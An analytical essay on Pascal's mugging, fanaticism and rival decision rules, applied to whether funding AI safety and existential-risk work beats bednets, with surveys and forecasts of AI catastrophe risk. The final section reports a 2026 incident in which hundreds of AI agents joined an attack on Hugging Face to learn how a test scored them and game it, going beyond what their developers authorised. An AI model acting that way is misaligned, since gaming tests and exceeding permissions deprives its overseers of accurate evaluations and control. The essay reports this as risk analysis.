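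Suppose a timid person has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and thinks no number of lives is large enough to justify cutting that chance to 9.9%. In the first round, they can split the 10% into a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, which is surely better. Each later round multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 rounds, they would have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and no chance of saving anyone otherwise, which is the trade they refused. So they must reject one of these rounds, even though each saves ten times as many lives with probability 9.9% and only one fewer with probability 0.1%.

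Recklessness causes a problem in the St Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite although every prize is finite. A reckless player who has just won 1,024 roubles would give them back to play again, and would do the same with any other prize. The game is then better than every result it could have, which seems impossible. Beckstead and Thomas build a similar gamble for any reckless view, without assuming expected value theory.

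They also show that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. They imagine descendants who are nearly certain that an infinite payoff is impossible and must divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for such a payoff. Reckless descendants would keep searching, perhaps for ever. In practice, recklessness might not change many decisions today, because the best way to reach an infinite payoff may be to help civilisation flourish. But it would change the reasons for those decisions, so that the main reason not to smoke, for example, would be the chance of living until somebody discovers endless bliss.

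### The case for fanaticism

Most philosophers who accept fanaticism do so reluctantly, because expected value theory implies it. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for it without relying on that theory. Wilkinson describes a donor who could give $2,000 to a bednet charity and certainly save one life. The donor could instead fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, with perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better, and would be even if the bednets saved a billion people.

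He accepts that this sounds absurd but distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than a safe one. People who treat a 1% risk as zero are poor judges of a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But nobody can picture 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life either, so the intuition that each of the devil's trades is worth taking deserves some of the same distrust.

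Bradley Monton, a philosopher who wants people to ignore tiny probabilities, objects that maximising expected value works well only over many repetitions, and people live only once. Wilkinson answers that countless people make moral decisions, so some of their long shots will eventually succeed. His answer is persuasive for moderately long shots. But if all 8 billion people alive gave their wallets to separate muggers, each with a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest, the chance that any mugger was honest would be below one in a million. For odds like those, his answer works only if there are infinitely many decision-makers, and he thinks the universe plausibly contains that many.

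Wilkinson shows that people who reject fanaticism must either let their rankings depend on scale or accept that an imperceptible fall in probability can outweigh any gain in value. Rankings depend on scale if, for example, saving one life for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, but saving 1,000 for certain is worse than a 90% chance of saving 2,000. That would be strange, since each life counts equally. A ceiling on value has the first consequence, and a probability threshold has the second.

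He also considers uncertainty about events that nobody can change. Suppose you prefer saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, and you don't know how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. For any target for the total value of history, the certain life makes the difference only if everything else falls short by less than one life. The long shot, if its prize is large enough, has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference whenever everything else falls short. If your uncertainty about the Indus Valley is wide enough, the long shot gives you a better chance of reaching any given target, so it must be the better choice. Yet you know that if you studied the Indus Valley and resolved that uncertainty, you would go back to preferring the certain life, whatever you had learned.

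Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. One can avoid it by judging an option only by the difference it makes, which leaves out the Indus Valley, but Beckstead and Thomas point to objections to that approach too. Wilkinson concludes that "the cure is worse than the disease", but he does not answer the problem with the St Petersburg game. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, reaches a more limited conclusion. He argues that rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with three very plausible principles, but that even a weak version of fanaticism follows only from more contentious premises.

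Another response is to stop looking for a rule that covers such cases. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post prompted by Beckstead and Thomas's paper, treats decision theory as a tool people can set aside when it leads to paradox. That is a sensible response to the devil's offers, but a foundation would still have to decide whether to set the theory aside for a project that lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸.

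### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Others suggested thresholds long before him. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen gives 1 in 10,000 for the naturalist Buffon and 1 in 144,768 for the mathematician Condorcet. Thorstad, on Reflective Altruism, gives 1 in a million for the mathematician Émile Borel and 1 in 2 quadrillion for Monton. (Thorstad's post calls Monton's paper a defence of fanaticism, but the paper argues against it.) Kosonen reports that Monton considers the choice of threshold "subjective within reason".

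Pascal could refuse Bostrom's mugger under all four thresholds, but his credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is only five times smaller than Monton's threshold. The asteroid search's 1 in 300 billion chance of preventing extinction is above Monton's threshold and far below the others.

The simplest version of the rule is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, gives the counterexample of a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If the upper limit is ten million, each result has a probability of about one in ten million. The game is obviously worth playing, but applying Borel's threshold would mean ignoring every result, which leaves nothing to evaluate.

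Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix called tail discounting. You rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, ignore a small slice of probability at each end except to break ties, and take the expected value of the rest. This handles Pruss's game, but the cut-off is still abrupt. If a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the cut-off, it counts as no better than an almost identical chance, just above the cut-off, of saving one life.

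For existential risk, it matters whether the threshold applies to outcomes or to the difference an action makes. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and a project lowers it by 10⁻⁸. Extinction and survival are both far too likely for tail discounting to ignore, so the 10⁻⁸ counts in full. The same reasoning applies to Thornley's stranger, who wants your wallet and says he can rig God's coin toss between heaven and hell. Heaven and hell each have a probability of one half, so tail discounting does not ignore your minute chance of shifting the odds. To justify keeping your wallet, you would have to ignore small chances of making a difference.

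The Global Priorities Institute explains that Kosonen rejects three ways of using probability thresholds against longtermism. The first is to say that existential risks are too improbable to count, which is hard to maintain when Ord puts the total risk at 1 in 6 over the next century. The second is to say that the future is too small once people ignore space settlement and digital minds. But a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years on Earth is above even Buffon's threshold, and it is enough for an expected payoff of 10¹⁴ lives. The third, which is harder to dismiss, is to say that nobody has a large enough chance of making the difference between extinction and survival.

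Ignoring small chances of making a difference is a problem because people can divide a large action into many small ones. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a house fire each year is about 1 in 365,000 each day, which is below the thresholds of Buffon and Condorcet. A homeowner who used either threshold and bought insurance one day at a time would ignore the risk of fire every day and never insure the house. Or suppose that $1 billion of spending lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, the figure Kosonen uses for AI safety. That reduction is above Borel's threshold. But if 100,000 donors each gave $10,000, each donor's share of the reduction would be one in ten billion, and a donor who used the same threshold would ignore it.

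Kosonen replies that the collective has a non-negligible chance of preventing extinction, even if each member's chance is tiny. This fits the donors well, since their gifts pay for one programme. It is less clear how to decide who belongs to a collective. If a trillion people each met a separate mugger with a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest, the chance that at least one of them got the reward would be about 1 in 10,000. Judging them as a collective would mean they should all take the muggers seriously, so a defender of the rule needs a reason to group donors but not victims.

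Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring improbable possibilities makes decisions depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of this rule leads either to verdicts as fanatical as the ones it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences. Cibinel also argues that letting the probability threshold vary with context does not help.

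Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes small objective chances from small credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works, and defends rounding down the credences. This avoids some of the awkward cases. You know the odds in a fair lottery with ten billion tickets, so buying a thousand tickets raises your chance of winning by a known amount. But nobody could explain why Pascal's credence in the mugger's claim should be 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 10⁻²⁰, so it seems a poor reason to hand over a wallet. The same applies to many credences in an astronomical future, and it may apply to Δp.

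### A ceiling on value

The devil's later trades also lose their appeal if additional years of happy life are worth less and less, so that no amount of them can exceed some total value. Suppose, purely for illustration, that saving n lives is worth

n / (n + 10¹¹)

which rises towards 1 without reaching it. Saving 8 billion lives is worth 0.074 and saving 10¹⁶ is worth 0.99999, so going on to 10⁵² adds only 0.00001. The 250,000 lives that $1 billion of bednets would save are worth 0.0000025. An existential-risk project with the same budget must therefore lower the risk by more than one in 400,000 to beat bednets, even if V is 10⁵².

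This removes the advantage of choosing an enormous V, but the choice of ceiling then determines the result. If 10¹⁶ replaces 10¹¹ in the formula and V is 10⁵², a reduction of one in 40 billion is enough.

Beckstead and Thomas object that a ceiling makes present decisions depend on remote events. The calculation above counted only the lives that each project saves. Suppose the ceiling applies instead to everyone who lives from now on, the baseline risk is 10%, and survival brings 10¹⁶ lives. In the 90% of cases where humanity survives, the total is so close to the ceiling that bednets add almost nothing. This cuts their value to roughly a tenth, and the project needs to lower the risk by only about one in four million. Including the hundred billion or so people already born lowers that figure to about one in eight million, although neither project can affect those people.

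A tiny chance of enough suffering would still dominate every decision unless there is also a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find that limit even harder to accept.

Being confident in a ceiling may not be enough. Many philosophers think people should handle uncertainty about ethics the way expected utility theory handles uncertainty about facts. If each theory that a person takes seriously ranks options by its own scale, u₁, u₂ and so on, and the person follows the theories whenever they all agree, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the person's overall scale is

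u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

where every α is above zero. If even one of the scales has no upper limit, neither does the sum. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that someone who gives any credence at all to a reckless theory must then be reckless too. They note that one could take this as an objection to handling moral uncertainty in this way, and that a person who simply follows the theory they find most credible avoids the problem.

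### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Refusing the devil's trades looks like ordinary caution, so risk aversion might seem to solve the problem. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory is the best-developed account that separates caution from the value of outcomes. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, r(p) might be p², so a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 25%.

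This weighting does not prevent fanaticism. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁵² lives gets a weight of 10⁻⁴⁰, but 10⁻⁴⁰ × 10⁵² is still a trillion lives. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a large enough payoff overcomes any such weight unless value has a ceiling or r gives some small probabilities zero or infinitesimal weight, which amounts to a threshold.

Risk aversion can instead turn the argument for preventing extinction upside down. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse longtermist may have reason to hasten extinction, because survival carries some chance of a vast and miserable future. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Let extinction be worth 0. If humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a wonderful future worth 100, an 85% chance of a modest one worth 1, and a 5% chance of a terrible one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 5.85,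 so someone who is neutral about risk would want humanity to survive. With r(p) = p², survival is worth

−100 + 0.95² × 101 + 0.10² × 99 ≈ −7.9

which is worse than extinction. The 10% chance of the best future gets a weight of only 1%, while the 5% chance of the worst gets nearly 10%.

This depends heavily on how likely the terrible future is. If its probability is 0.5% instead of 5%, and the modest future is 4.5 percentage points more likely, the cautious person values survival at about 1 and so wants it after all. If there are no terrible futures, extinction is the worst outcome, so giving bad outcomes more weight strengthens the case for preventing it.

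Even with the original numbers, hastening extinction is a poor choice for someone who has any other way to reduce the danger. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the modest one does about thirty times as much good, on the cautious person's own scale, as raising the chance of extinction by one point. Ranking extinction above survival also does not make it permissible to cause extinction, since that would mean killing everyone alive. These replies still leave a problem for risk-averse longtermists who expect a substantial chance of vast suffering. For them, improving the quality of the future may be far more important than preventing extinction.

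### Which arguments survive

The table compares three $1 billion projects with $1 billion of bednets under each rule. The calculations assume a baseline risk of 10% and treat V as certain if humanity survives, except when V is 10⁵², which is given Bostrom's 1% credence.

| Rule | Δp = 10⁻³, V = 8 × 10⁹ | Δp = 10⁻⁸, V = 10¹⁶ | Δp = 10⁻²⁰, V = 10⁵² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value in full | Beats bednets | Beats bednets | Beats bednets |
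| Ignore outcomes below one in a million | Beats bednets | Beats bednets | Beats bednets |
| Ignore differences below one in a million | Beats bednets | Loses | Loses |
| Ignore differences below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Beats bednets | Beats bednets | Loses |
| Ceiling on value, with 10¹¹ in the formula | Beats bednets | Loses | Loses |
| Extra weight on bad outcomes, r(p) = p² | Beats bednets | Beats bednets unless terrible futures are likely enough | Beats bednets unless terrible futures are likely enough |

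Ignoring improbable outcomes doesn't defeat the case for any of the three projects, because a 1% credence is far above the threshold, but it does defeat arguments that rely on a much smaller credence in the payoff. Thorstad warns that when a longtermist's best scenarios depend on several uncertain claims, their probability can fall below even Monton's threshold. Eight independent claims with a 1% chance each would be enough, since the chance that all eight are true is 10⁻¹⁶.

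The rules give different results for both of the projects with a smaller Δp, but the choice between Borel's threshold and Monton's matters only for the one with a Δp of 10⁻⁸. A probability above the threshold also doesn't settle how much a person should give up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt against a one-in-a-million danger is sensible, but denies that this justifies unlimited sacrifices for a huge payoff at the same odds. The project valued only by its benefits to people alive now beats bednets under every rule in the table, provided $1 billion can lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

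## The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Defenders of AI safety often point to the size of the danger but seldom try to show that a particular $1 billion project would lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a figure he considers absurdly high, in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with people from the large AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss.

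If they are even roughly right, the baseline risk is far higher than the one in 10 quadrillion chance that Pascal gave his mugger. That would answer a critic who thinks the danger is imaginary, but it wouldn't show that anyone can do much to reduce it.

### Why a high risk is not enough

In Thornley's story, the stranger's offer to fix God's coin toss is worthless even though the chance of catastrophe is 50%. The same would be true if a stranger in an alley promised to deflect an asteroid that had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.

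Thornley accepts that the common defence works better for governments than for individuals. If the risk is high, it is fairly safe to assume that the world, or the United States government, could reduce it substantially, but it is far more doubtful that one person could. The defence therefore addresses the worry that a government is about to fall for a Pascal's mugging, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to change jobs to work on the risk.

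A higher risk does not always mean that extra work can achieve more, either. Controlling advanced AI might need no special effort, be fairly easy in the time available, be a close call, or be nearly impossible. Extra work matters most if it is a close call. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 99% presumably thinks control is nearly impossible, and so should expect less from another year of research than someone who puts the risk at 50%.

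Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme multiplies the odds of survival by 1.01, whatever those odds are.

| Risk before | Odds of survival before | Risk after | Reduction (Δp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 0.990% | 0.0098 pp |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 9.91% | 0.089 pp |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 49.75% | 0.25 pp |
| 99% | 1 to 99 | 98.99% | 0.0099 pp |

The programme achieves about as much when the risk is 99% as when it is 1%. Real research may not follow this pattern, but the example shows why nobody can infer Δp from an estimate of the danger.

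### A chain of ordinary probabilities

One defender of AI safety work tried in 2015 to estimate Δp directly, with figures that someone in the field might believe:

1. There is a 10% chance that humanity will create a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, within 100 years.
2. There is a 30% chance that people can solve the problem of making it safe if they work on it harder and earlier.
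3. Five suitable researchers who start now and work on it for their whole careers would raise the chance of a solution by 1% of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points.

The team's contribution is then

10% × 30% × 1% = 0.03%

and each member's share is 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 in 17,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is 480,000 lives in expectation for each researcher. None of the steps involves a vast future population.

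The third figure was easier to accept in 2015, when five people would have increased the total effort by about 20%. If a thousand people now do comparable work, another five would increase the total effort by 0.5%, a fortieth as much. If progress is proportional to the increase in effort, each newcomer's share falls to about 1 in 670,000.

The 10% now looks too low, however. In a survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was an even chance by 2042 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026, in Hungarian). Replacing 10% with 80% raises the newcomer's share to about 1 in 83,000. The chain also assumes that failing to solve the problem leads to catastrophe. If that is true only half the time, the share halves.

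Updating two rough guesses and adding a third changed the answer by a factor of ten. Even the lowest of these figures is billions of times higher than Pascal's credence in the mugger, and anyone who thinks the inputs are too optimistic can say which one and why. But the answer depends heavily on the 1%, which is a guess about how productive research will be.

### Voting, seat belts and jet engines

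People often act on chances as small as these, for example when they vote. In an election with n voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly k/n, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the election is. With 50 million voters and a k of 5, the chance is one in 10 million. If the better party's victory would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people, the vote is worth $1,000 in expectation. A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to be decisive but also increases the number of people who benefit.

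Lewis argues that most small probabilities aren't Pascalian, and draws on safety engineering to show this. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the training would almost certainly come to no harm, yet most people admire those who take it seriously. Greaves and MacAskill, whom Reflective Altruism quotes, make a similar point about seat belts and cycle helmets. Driving 500 miles or cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to take precautions.

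How small a chance looks depends on how much one counts as a single action, as with house insurance bought one day at a time. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a road without looking adds about 8 in a million to the risk of injury. Someone who did that once a day for 60 years would have about a 16% chance of being injured by it.

These comparisons refute the objection that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to bother with, but they are less helpful in deciding whether AI safety work has even that chance of success. Past elections and opinion polls provide a basis for estimating k, and engineers have records of millions of flights. For AI safety, the one-in-a-million figure is disputed and may be too high by several orders of magnitude.

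### Who makes the difference, and in which direction

A society can choose among policies that affect every AI developer, while a single funder or worker adds to what others already do. If other funders would have paid for a project anyway, a grant to it achieves less than the project does. Similarly, if a researcher would lower the risk by 1 in 20,000, but the next candidate for the job would have achieved 80% of that, the researcher's own contribution is a reduction of 1 in 100,000.

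If 10,000 people in a field each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one in a hundred. If they all stayed away because their own chances of making a difference were small, they would leave everyone worse off by their own standards. This is a good reply to someone who thinks one in a million is too small in principle, but it doesn't help if the 10,000 people together achieve nothing.

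Efforts to prevent a catastrophe might also do harm. One of Thornley's readers pointed out that many people in AI safety think some respected projects in the field are making a catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. For example, research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably also makes them easier to sell, which could speed up development before anyone knows how to control more powerful systems.

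If a grant has a 3 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing one, the net Δp is 1 in 10,000. Doubt about the direction of an effect can reduce Δp further. If a donor thinks a project is 55% likely to lower the risk by some amount and 45% likely to raise it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only a tenth of that amount.

People who have worked at AI laboratories disagree about whether to work there. SMARTmania reports that Nanda told his interviewers he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Both want to prevent the same catastrophe, so their choices are some evidence that even the sign of Δp (whether the work helps or harms) can be hard to judge.

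### How researchers and forecasters rate the danger

The best-known figures for the baseline risk come from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question.

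AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had risen to 10%, and the mean to 18.3%. Portfolio reports that across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

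Opinion probably shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small group in the middle changes its mind. The mean rose by only about an eighth. Answers also varied widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reproduces figures from a survey of the same date, apparently this one, in which a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

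Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to do so. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the possible effect in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers are three times as likely to answer, then a survey in which 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more would correspond to about 20% of all researchers. The same assumption would reduce the 2024 survey's figure from 51% to about 26%. The median would then fall below 10%, but about a quarter of the field would still put the risk at 10% or more.

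The wording of the questions may also push answers up. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from the doomers' perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its method. The timing questions in the 2024 survey show how much wording can matter. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Those two dates should be close together, and the survey's organisers don't know why they are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main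 weaknesses of expert surveys.

In a separate study that used an open question, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a person can put a danger at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. But it suggests that many respondents don't act on the probabilities they give.

In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people, including specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. From June to October 2022, the participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with incentives for doing it well. Their views hardly converged. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100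 in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years, while the median AI expert gave 12%.

Part of that gap may reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical of their field.

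The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Between May and June 2026, it asked them how likely the same kind of catastrophe was. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years.

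| Group and date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | The same | 2.1% |
| AI experts on the panel, 2026 | The same | 5% |
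| Superforecasters on the panel, 2026 | The same | 2.4% |
| People at a 2026 summit on existential security | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The summit's attendees were leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities, so a high figure is unsurprising. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an even higher median answer, between 40% and 60%, before anyone had spoken.

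Superforecasters' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 barely changed between 2022 and 2026, although AI advanced greatly in those years. Their estimate for 2030 rose from 0.01% to 0.1%. The 2022 and 2026 groups contained different people, so neither comparison is exact.

The outcomes in the table also differ. Killing a tenth of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered, while a permanent loss of human control might be one even if nobody died. None of these figures is exactly the baseline risk in the formula, which is the risk if the work in question is not done, because forecasters take into account whatever safety work and regulation they expect. One of Hanania's readers suspects that some optimistic forecasters assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. If so, those forecasters would put the risk without such efforts higher than the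 number they give.

Frequent repetition doesn't make the 10% estimate more reliable either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of putting AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. The models had probably learned from published polls, and people can repeat a familiar number in much the same way.

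### Whether such figures should guide policy

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such forecasts. They accept that evidence of an existential risk may come too late to be useful. They reply that governments still have to set priorities and, for example, spend little time on the risk of alien invasion.

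The objection concerns forecasts of rare, unique or distant events outside purely physical systems. No species is known to have built a superintelligence, so forecasters of AI risk have no record of past cases like an insurer's record of fires. Nobody has a theory for calculating a probability of extinction from facts about a computer program, either. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.

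Forecasting records so far do not favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did equally well overall, which gives no reason to prefer 12% to 2.1%, or the reverse. Even if one group had done better, accuracy about 2025 is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

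Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident that it is negligible, or that restricting AI would make matters worse. A government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate, even if it never states one. It could instead look for policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates. Another of Hanania's readers suggests that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since in either case a government should want to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

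That seems right about whether to act at all, but not about how much to spend. A policy that removes a fixed share of the risk is worth eight and a half times as much if the risk is 17% as it is if the risk is 2%. The comparison with alien invasion is also weaker than it first appears, because the people who build AI systems are among those warning about them, and their systems already break rules in ways nobody intended.

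Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no policy should depend on whether the risk is 5% or 10%. But their argument doesn't support an estimate such as one in a billion, because that would require the kind of knowledge they say nobody has. Their argument applies even more strongly to the marginal probability that additional work would prevent a catastrophe, which hardly anyone has tried to survey.

### How much the work could lower the risk

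The most widely cited estimate is Greaves and MacAskill's. Reflective Altruism quotes them as putting the chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI at no less than 1 in 100,000. They reach this by multiplying two figures. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe over the next century, and suppose that the spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur:

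0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000

The 0.1% is cautious, since every group in the table of forecasts gives a figure at least twenty times higher. The 1% is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgment and has no comparable support. Calling it a lower bound requires already being confident that the spending would do more good than harm. The next table shows how the reduction in risk depends on both figures.

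| Baseline risk | $1 billion prevents 1% of cases | Prevents 0.01% | Prevents 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the spending has to lower the risk by more than about 1 in 32,000 to do more good than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is only a third of that, so their argument still depends on counting future generations. With a baseline risk of 2% or 10%, the spending would do more good than bednets only if it prevented about 1% of catastrophes. The table's most favourable entry, 1 in 1,000, equals the 0.1 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley assume for a programme of government spending. Surveys about the danger can help a reader choose the baseline risk (the table's rows),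 but not the share of catastrophes that the money would prevent (its columns).

For the more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to imagine two worlds in 2030: a slow-progress world where AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress world where it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt.

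The difference of 8 percentage points suggests how much a society might gain by slowing AI down. To use two invented figures, suppose a funder's grants raise the chance of the slow world by one percentage point and 100 people contribute equally to the work.

| Who acts | What they change | Reduction in risk (Δp) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments acting together | The slow world replaces the rapid one | 8 pp |
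| One funder | The slow world becomes 1 pp more likely | 0.08 pp |
| One of 100 staff | A hundredth of the funder's effect | 0.0008 pp, or 1 in 125,000 |

The three rows describe the same danger and the same policy, but the reductions differ by a factor of 10,000. So a politician can be right that slowing AI could make an enormous difference, and a campaigner can also be right that her own chance of affecting the outcome is tiny.

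However, the 8-point reduction may overstate what a policy could achieve. AI might progress slowly because it is harder to build than people expected, and such AI could be less dangerous for reasons that a treaty would not reproduce. If only some countries slowed down, the work might move to others. The forecasts also concern mass deaths, not extinction, so multiplying the reduction by all future generations would be a mistake.

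Δp also depends on what others will do anyway. The median expert on the panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block or restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists expect smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a campaign for such rules might only bring them forward by a year or two, and its Δp would depend on how dangerous that period would have been without them.

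### What the events of 2026 add

The attack on Hugging Face in July is the most closely studied case of AI agents exceeding what their developers had authorised. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to game it. Insider.gr reports that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

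Such an incident should change a person's estimate of the danger, but how much depends on what else could explain it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that present methods will fail to control much more capable AI. If they think the attack was twice as likely if this is true than if it is false, their estimate should rise to 33%. If they mostly accept Breakthrough Journal's explanation, that the attack resulted from impossible tasks and a badly secured test, they might think it was only 1.2 times as likely, and their estimate would rise to 23%. These likelihoods are judgments that the investigation could not supply.

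The effect on Δp is even harder to work out. An attack by current systems gives researchers a real failure to study while the damage is limited, which makes their work more promising. But it also shows that a leading company could not keep its agents inside a test, which makes the problem look harder. Δp also depends on the political response. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Irving thinks this is not enough, because the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own. An advocate may achieve more than before if companies are now more willing to listen, but achieves less if they would have slowed down after the attack anyway.

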